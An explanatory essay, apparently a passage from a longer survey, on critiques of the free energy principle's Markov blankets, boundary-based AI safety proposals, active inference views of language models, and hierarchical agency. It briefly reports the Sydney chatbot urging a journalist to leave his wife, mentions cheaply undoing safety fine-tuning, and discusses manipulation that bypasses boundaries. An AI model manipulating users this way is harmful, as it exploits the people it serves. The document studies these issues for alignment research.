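Some of Friston's papers defined the blanket by the absence of direct influence between inside and outside, and others by conditional independence. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) used counterexamples to show that neither definition implies the other. In one of their systems, inside and outside have no direct link but keep a correlation of 0.15 given the sensory and active states. In another, they are directly linked, but the numbers happen to cancel and leave them conditionally independent.

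Biehl and colleagues also doubted that the "beliefs" should be attributed to the internal states. Later versions of the theory assign the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket's state. The blanket's state determines which internal state that is, so the most likely internal state can't carry more information about the outside than the blanket does.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold. They studied weakly linked linear systems, the simplest that can have the required loop of perception and action. To a first approximation these systems always have a blanket, but to a second approximation they usually don't, unless particular terms cancel. The derivation also forbids certain solenoidal flows between the parts, which are motions that circulate among the system's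 states without changing how probable they are, like water going round a basin. Aguilera and colleagues found that having a blanket without the forbidden flows requires nearly symmetric influence between an organism and its environment. Such symmetry is rare in living things. An eye, for example, responds to the sun without affecting it.

They also objected that Friston's derivation concerns the average motion of a system given the state of its blanket, but what a system actually does next depends on its history too. They compared this to saying that a population of organisms maximizes its fitness on average, which would tell us little about what any one organism does.

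### Friston's replies and the move to paths

In their reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston, Da Costa and Parr accepted that the two conditions are independent. They said the principle applies only where both hold, which early papers had not made explicit. This restriction keeps the mathematics valid, but the principle no longer covers everything that lasts.

Others tried to show that blankets are common anyway. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) worked out exactly when missing links produce a blanket. They argued that if parts of a large system interact only with their neighbours, the terms that prevent a blanket will probably vanish, but they left open whether real systems meet this condition. In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Ramstead cited a result that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems gain variables, but that result is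 about "soft" blankets, which allow slight violations of the blanket condition. In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) still called blankets "highly unusual" in living systems.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, responded differently. He judged the derivations by Aguilera and colleagues "largely correct" but not fatal to the principle, and conjectured that it would hold if its probabilities were assigned to whole paths through time. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) developed that version, which needs no steady state, in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. In their definition of a blanket, the path of the internal states is independent of the path of the external states, given the entire path of the blanket.

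Given the blanket's full history, the inside and outside of the one-way chain are now independent, because the inside responds only to the blanket and its own noise. But the inside and outside of the two-way system are no longer independent, because both push on the blanket variable. Its history reveals roughly the combined size of the two pushes, so the more the outside contributed, the less the inside must have.

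| System | Independent given the blanket's present value? | Independent given the blanket's whole path? |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | no (−1/24) | yes |
| Two-way, equal strength | yes (0) | no |

Friston's division of the blanket into sensory and active states prevents the second failure, because no single blanket variable is then influenced by both sides. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) write the boundary as one block that both sides influence, but still state that the paths are independent. Strictly, that independence requires the division.

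The critics were right about steady states, and Beck and Ramstead now say that systems with the right wiring don't generally have blankets at steady state. The path version is sound, but its blanket follows from the wiring alone. Once a scientist has classified the variables as internal, external, sensory and active, and checked that the forbidden links are missing, the independence adds nothing new. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system "and nothing else".

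### Boundaries as a safety property

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, arrived at nearly the same account by starting from Pearl's work on causation. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he wanted a definition of a living system's boundary that would help with several alignment problems, such as keeping an AI system contained and getting it to accept correction. He started from Pearl because he found Friston's writing "somewhat inscrutable" on what counts as a decision or an action.

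Critch divides the world into the *viscera* V (the inside), an *active boundary* A that the viscera mainly control, a *passive boundary* P that the environment mainly controls, and the environment E. He then measures how much influence bypasses the boundary between one time step and the next, marked with a prime:

Infiltration = I(V′,A′; E | V,A,P)

Exfiltration = I(E′,P′; V | E,A,P)

Here I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, or how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Suppose the viscera include one yes-or-no setting, and a radio signal that bypasses the boundary resets it to match a coin toss outside. Infiltration at that step is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the signal gets through only one time in ten, infiltration is 0.036 nats. Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" when infiltration and exfiltration are both small. Because he compares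 one moment with the next, he avoids the steady-state problem. The one-way chain has no infiltration or exfiltration if each step is too short for anything to cross the blanket.

Critch says a living system must also make decisions. He represents its decisions with a rule that predicts V′ and A′ from V, A and P alone. The rule can be exact only if infiltration is zero. The system survives as long as its decisions keep such a rule roughly accurate.

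He thinks it is a "crucial mistake" to add that the system minimizes free energy, for three reasons. First, many organisms settle for what is good enough. Second, organisms can bargain to save energy and use it for whatever else they like. Third, he expects real organisms to exist because they keep themselves going as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise. The second reason seems to confuse variational free energy with the energy an animal gets from food. The third is better, though Friston could answer that being a functioning decision-maker is one of the states an organism expects to occupy.

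Critch hopes that very different agents could agree on "respect boundaries" as a rule for safety. Mutual information and causation don't depend on anyone's tastes, so he conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop norms around them. Respecting a boundary still allows things to cross it. When two paramecia open up to exchange DNA, neither violates the other, because each opened according to its own decision rule.

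David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, hoped to use boundaries in his Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for building AI systems that people can check against formal specifications. Chris Lakin, who collected and explained work on the subject, wrote that most or all active harm from AI could be described as a forceful violation of the causal separation between people and their environment. He suggested that an AI system might find people's Markov blankets by causal discovery (inferring from data what influences what) and then avoid infiltrating them.

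Infiltration alone can't be the safety property, because a manipulative message reaches someone through their eyes and ears, which belong to P, and so adds nothing to infiltration however much damage it does. Critch's appeal to decision rules is meant to deal with such cases, but it requires someone to specify which ways of changing a person's mind leave their decision rule intact, and the blanket doesn't help with that. Scott Garrabrant, who praised the work highly, doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since both sides or neither may seem to control some of it. These ambiguous parts also cause trouble for blankets over paths. Another commenter asked how the definition would handle a baby, which has no boundary of its own before conception and acquires one over years.

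### An agent that moves

In November 2023, Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that seemed to rule out blankets as boundaries altogether. In a network whose variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of those variables. If a grasshopper will hop left or right depending on what it sees, the network covers both possibilities, so any fixed set either includes some empty air or leaves out part of the grasshopper. Observing which way it hopped doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution before the outcome is known. A modeller could avoid this problem by starting with a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but would then have identified the agent without using a blanket.

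John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this applies only to blankets made of nodes in a given network. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, including a complicated function of the physics. For example, the temperature of the grasshopper's skin is well defined even though the skin moves. Wentworth then objected to his own reply that defining such a variable presumably requires already knowing where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that we can know that skin temperature, light at the skin and so on add up to a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He withdrew the original argument, accepting that it had made an unnecessary assumption.

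But Demski pointed out a problem with this retreat. Arrows in the original network connect regions of space and time, not constructed quantities such as skin temperature. Without arrows between these quantities, we can't say which are inputs and which are outputs, a distinction Critch needs. One suggestion was to build a second, higher-level causal model and require that interventions on it match interventions on the physics. That could work in principle, but nobody in the exchange worked it out, and an AI system told to respect boundaries would still have to find the right variables for itself.

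### Detecting blankets that move

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm addresses part of this problem. It uses measurements of many small elements to label each one, at each moment, as environment, boundary of an object, or interior of an object. The labels can change, so an object can move or exchange matter with its surroundings, but an element can't go from interior to environment without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm summarizes each group with a few large-scale variables and simultaneously fits the labels and the laws governing those variables.

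If labels can move, a huge number of blankets are possible, so Beck and Ramstead need a further principle to choose among them. They use Occam's razor, preferring the division that gives the system as a whole the simplest dynamics. Their example is a flame burning along a fuse. If a thing must always consist of the same matter, any stretch of fuse counts as a thing and the flame doesn't. If the boundary can move with the point at ignition temperature, the flame has one too.

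In simple numerical experiments, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a standard example of chaos) and a simulated cell. This is progress on the grasshopper case, since the labels can follow something whose path nobody fixed in advance. But "correctly" here means as a person would have labelled them, and in these cases a person can already see the answer. The algorithm also assumes that its large-scale variables influence each other only in the ways a blanket allows. To show that the boundaries are causal, as Demski wanted, an experimenter would have to intervene on an inferred boundary and see whether the object responds as the fitted laws predict.

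Nave's objection about pendulums applies to blankets too, since a Newton's cradle is a row of pendulums. A rock also has a clear boundary, which may last longer than any animal's. One could answer that a rock does nothing to maintain itself, whereas an injured animal heals, or require a minimum exchange of information across the boundary. But these answers add a requirement beyond having a blanket, so the blanket isn't what makes the animal an agent.

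*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* deals with rocks by sorting systems into kinds. *Inert* particles have no active states. *Strange* particles have active states that affect their internal states only through the senses, so they have to infer their own actions as they infer everything else. Friston and colleagues suggest that the strange kind may fit sentient behaviour. This kind excludes rocks, but an ordinary thermostat seems to qualify, because its heater affects its internal switch only by changing the temperature the switch senses.

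## What the theory has been used for in AI

In 2023, many people in AI alignment thought of a language model as a passive predictor of text, or as a simulator of whoever might have written it, and some based safety ideas on that view. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued in *Predictive Minds* that language models already fit active inference in most respects, but lacked a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects of their actions. They argued that models would become more like agents once they had this loop.

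### Language models and the missing loop

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Kulveit and colleagues compare this training to perception because it adjusts a generative model to reduce prediction error. They count the model's outputs as actions because people post them online, carry out the plans in them and feed them into other software. Some of the resulting text ends up in the training data of later models, but this feedback loop is very slow. Someone who moves a hand sees it move at once, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and the new training data reflected little of what the old model had done.

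Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close in three ways, from slowest to fastest:

1. A model's outputs appear on the internet, and developers train the next model on them.
2. Developers fine-tune (train further) later versions on users' conversations with the model.
3. The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

Kulveit and colleagues predicted that models would then become more self-aware. Someone whose only senses were the feeds from dozens of security cameras could try to find themselves by looking for a person with their own hair colour, but it would be quicker to wave a hand and see who waves. The researchers also predicted that models would learn to change the world to match the models' own predictions, even if nobody was trying to make them more like agents.

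Filan raised doubts about this in his interview with Kulveit. He said that the person watching the cameras could find themselves by looking for the desk with all the monitors, and that a chatbot already perceives its own actions, because each token it produces becomes part of the text it reads next. Kulveit answered that acting is usually a faster and more reliable way to find yourself, and that a loop that exists only during a conversation does not change what the model has learned.

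By 2026 the loop is much tighter, largely because developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. A model writes some code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and training rewards it if the code eventually works. Kulveit and colleagues had mentioned training environments in which a model's actions affect its reward, but they called these a minimal version of the loop, since nothing the model does in deployment feeds back into them. They were right that models would become more like agents and that commercial incentives would drive the change, but much of it came from the training environments they had set aside. Reinforcement learning also explains the change more simply, since a model rewarded for finishing long tasks gets better at finishing them. Kulveit told Filan that his preference for the active inference frame might be partly aesthetic, though he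 thinks reinforcement learning has trouble describing the first stage of training, which has no reward.

Today's agents therefore don't test the more distinctive prediction, that reducing prediction error is enough to make a model act to change the world. One reason to doubt this prediction is that ordinary training fits a model to existing text and doesn't reward it for having made that text easier to predict. Suppose people use some word in 1% of their articles, and 30% of next year's training articles come from this year's model. If each model uses the word as often as its training data did, the rate stays at 1%. If developers instead fine-tune the model to use the word in 5% of its articles, the fine-tuning raises the rate in the next training set to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5%, or 2.2%.

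Kulveit made a similar point to Filan. He said a model trained only to predict text has no equivalent of an animal's fixed expectation of a normal body temperature, but fine-tuning fixes some of its beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say, and the model may then pull other text towards those beliefs. Filan pointed out that people can undo the safety fine-tuning of a very large model for less than $100, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had created anything like a fundamental drive. Kulveit agreed that a model's fixed beliefs are much shallower than a person's, because developers add them at the end of training, whereas a person builds their whole picture of the world around theirs.

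The comparison is more useful for thinking about hallucination, where a model presents falsehoods as fact. Kulveit and colleagues ask us to imagine hearing conversations that switch at random between years, places and speakers. If somebody draws a sword and shouts about heretics, we might be hearing a history lesson, a fantasy novel or a video game. A listener who learned from such conversations would have little reason to treat the real world as special. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving models training documents in a more stable context and marking which text the model produced itself. Developers could try both without accepting the rest of the theory.

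### A measure of agency

If predictors can turn into agents by degrees, it would help to measure how far a system has gone. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, propose a way to do this. They borrow the idea from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's symptoms and then look at which of its parameters produce them.

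One proposed definition of agency has three criteria. An agent acts on its own beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer can explain those actions by tracing them back to its beliefs and desires. In an active inference agent, the prior preferences serve as the desires.

The measure itself is *empowerment*, an older idea from robotics and AI:

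Empowerment = max I(A; O′)

I(A; O′) is the mutual information between the agent's action and its next observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. If every pair of actions leads either to the same observations or to completely different ones, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of effectively different actions.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on a simulated T-maze. One randomly assigned arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and a cue at the bottom of the maze shows which is which. An agent that enters an arm cannot leave and keeps getting the cheese or the shock.

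| Situation | Effectively different actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 (left and right look the same) | 1 bit |
| Inside an arm | 1 | 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

Their agent plans only one step ahead, but it should still visit the cue first because the cue provides one bit of information. They conclude that an agent minimizing free energy gains empowerment without having it as a separate goal. They call the three situations intermediate, low and high agency.

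These are, in effect, scores for places in a maze, since the same agent has one bit of agency at the start and none while it is eating the cheese. The calculation uses only the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, not its prior preferences or expected free energy, so a reinforcement learner with the same beliefs would get the same score. Wilson and colleagues consider counting only the actions an agent would choose given its preferences, but they note that an agent that loves cheese would then always score zero. The score also depends on how the experimenter lists the observations. The T-maze that comes with pymdp, a software package for active inference, has 24 possible observations, and empowerment there is already at its maximum at the start, so Wilson and colleagues designed a smaller maze.

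Another problem with the rationality criterion is that an active inference agent can't fail it. Wilson and colleagues write that when such an agent behaves oddly, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or model, never in how it makes decisions. They set the agent's beliefs by hand and didn't try the method on a language model, whose beliefs nobody can observe directly. They also recommend physical constraints for systems with no agency, and social norms or changes to preferences for systems with a lot of it. They didn't test that advice in the maze, and cutting off the power would still stop a system with high empowerment.

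### Agents made of other agents

Kulveit founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague after leaving the Future of Humanity Institute. The group studies worlds with many people and many AI systems, since he thinks the usual picture of one person and one AI leaves out too much. Its most ambitious project is a theory of hierarchical agency, in which agents such as companies consist of smaller agents such as departments and employees. Kulveit follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling something an agent when it is efficient to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, as when we say that a cat is chasing a mouse instead of giving a much longer physical description of the cat.

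In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit sets out what he wants from the mathematics. The whole and its parts should be the same type of object, so that the theory applies at any level. Voting theory doesn't meet this requirement, because it takes agents as input and produces something like a contract. Each level should also be able to have its own beliefs and to have goals about other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. The mathematics should also describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency and its parts lose agency as a result.

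His example is a cult. Its members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, but when asked, they say they approve of what they are doing. Their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) match the cult's goals, so nothing is wrong according to a theory that considers only whether people get what they want.

Kulveit's other example is Sydney, the code name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a *New York Times* journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife. Most people took this as blatant misalignment. Kulveit doesn't dispute that, but he points out that the journalist probably wanted a sensational story, which the chatbot gave him, and that Microsoft had told it to be engaging. When an AI system receives conflicting wishes and no method for resolving them, almost anything it does fits some of them. Kulveit would like a theory for judging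 which ways of resolving such conflicts are good, ideally one that can express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

Active inference appeals to him because it describes everything as roughly one type of thing, beliefs, and because in its accounts of the brain, influence runs both up and down the hierarchy. He told Filan that he sees it as a good starting point and does not claim to have the formalism yet.

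In *Free-Energy Equilibria*, Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, including Kulveit (2024), began to study how agents at the same level relate to each other. Each agent minimizes the divergence between what it believes will happen and what it prefers to happen. In a free-energy equilibrium, every agent does this given what the others do. Hyland and colleagues propose to study cooperation by comparing these equilibria with what happens when the agents minimize their free energy jointly.

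A prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. We can turn these payoffs into preferences by taking exponentials, as with rewards.

| | Chance that each cooperates | Free energy of each |
|---|---|---|
| Each minimizes its own | 27% | 1.01 nats |
| Both minimize the total | 62% | 0.49 nats |

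In the second row, the pair behaves exactly like a single agent whose preferences are the geometric mean of the two players' preferences, rescaled to add up to 1. The whole is therefore the same type of object as its parts. But it has no goals about what the players should want, and either player could still do better by going back to defecting. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) notes that a game typically has many of these equilibria, and that in some of them a few agents control the rest, a problem closer to that of the cult.

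Markov blankets offer another way to get from parts to a whole. According to *As One and Many* (2024), a group of active inference agents that maintains its own blanket can be a larger active inference agent, with its own generative model. Here too, the parts and the whole are the same type of object, as Kulveit wanted. But a cult and a happy family could both have blankets, so having one doesn't show whether a group is good for its members. *A Collective Variational Principle* (2026), which combines free energy with game theory, does make a testable prediction that an agent's influence on a group should not simply rise or fall as its senses become more precise. The paper's tests on neural, biological and artificial systems support this, but the prediction is about influence and doesn't answer Kulveit's questions about loyalty and kindness.

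Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks active inference lacks an account of conflict inside an agent. If two parts of a mind put a plan's chance of working at 0.3 and 0.7, and the mind averages them to get 0.5, the second part can raise the average to 0.65 by claiming to be certain. Ngo proposes that the parts bet on predictions in a market, bid for control of actions in an auction and vote on values, because well-designed versions of these mechanisms leave less to gain from exaggerating. He calls the resulting theory coalitional agency. He says he is confused about how minimizing expected free energy works, and describes his proposal as vague and tentative.

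A reviewer of Kulveit's post, probably the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a test for whether a group has intentions of its own. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. Flipping can be best for a player who thinks the other will anticipate any definite choice. But it can't be the single best choice for the pair, because the pair has no opponent to outguess, and a random mixture of outcomes is never better than the best outcome in it. So if both players flip, each can have an intention even though the pair has none. The reviewer calls the model, which doesn't use free energy, extremely simplistic. It is also too permissive, since two strangers who both happen to choose heads would count as having a collective intention.

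### Networks that share beliefs

In 2022, Friston and colleagues proposed building AI as a network of many active inference systems, including people, rather than as one very powerful system. Each system would have its own generative model, but the models would partly overlap, so the systems could pass each other beliefs about the parts they share. They would look for information that reduces their uncertainty, as the animal in the berry example did. The first step would be a common language for describing places and things, and a protocol for exchanging messages in it.

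Supporters see this as a way to make AI safe as well as intelligent. LessWrong's entry on the *free energy principle* describes building such ecosystems as a possible solution to the alignment problem and another way of thinking about it. The systems' beliefs would be explicit, so people could inspect them, and systems that understood each other's beliefs might cooperate more easily.

Systems that share beliefs can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two systems start out undecided about whether a bridge is safe, and each then sees separate evidence that favours "safe" by four to one. Together they should reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second system sends back a belief that already includes the first one's evidence, and the first treats it all as new, the first reaches 64 to 1, or 98%. Belief propagation, one of the methods Friston and colleagues suggest, avoids this by leaving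 out of each message whatever came from its recipient. In a network with loops, though, the same evidence can still return by another path.

Goals are a bigger problem, because two systems can agree about every fact and still have opposite prior preferences, which gives each a reason to send the other false messages. Friston and colleagues base their account of collective intelligence on shared narratives and shared goals. But if a network can work safely only if its members share goals, someone still has to give them the right goals, which is the original alignment problem.

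In 2025, Bo Wen proposed making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer by having language models within an active inference system write out their beliefs and preferences in ordinary language, so that people could read and correct them. Wen outlined experiments on abstract reasoning puzzles but reported no results. The proposal depends on the written beliefs being the ones that drive the system's behaviour.

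VERSES AI, where Friston became chief scientist, tried to turn shared intelligence into products. In December 2023 it published an open letter inviting OpenAI to work with it. VERSES cited OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. The letter was a bid for attention, and VERSES offered little evidence in it that it was close to AGI.

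In 2025, the company's researchers and Friston introduced AXIOM, a program that learns simple video games. AXIOM assumes that the screen contains objects that move and collide, expands its model when new objects and events appear, and plans using expected free energy. The team gave it 10,000 steps in each of ten games and compared it with DreamerV3 and BBF, two strong reinforcement learning systems. AXIOM generally scored as well as they did or better, with a much smaller model. This is the best evidence so far that a system built on active inference can compete with standard methods. But the team designed the games, which consist of simple moving shapes, and AXIOM's assumptions about objects suit them well. Those assumptions don't come from the free energy principle, and a reinforcement learner could use them too.

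On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations and looking for "strategic alternatives", which often means a sale or merger. This ends the most prominent commercial attempt to build on active inference, but it isn't evidence against active inference itself, because companies can fail for many reasons unrelated to their science. Friston still listed VERSES as an affiliation in May 2025, in Spisak and Friston's *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025). In his April 2026 paper with Wilson and colleagues, he listed only University College London.
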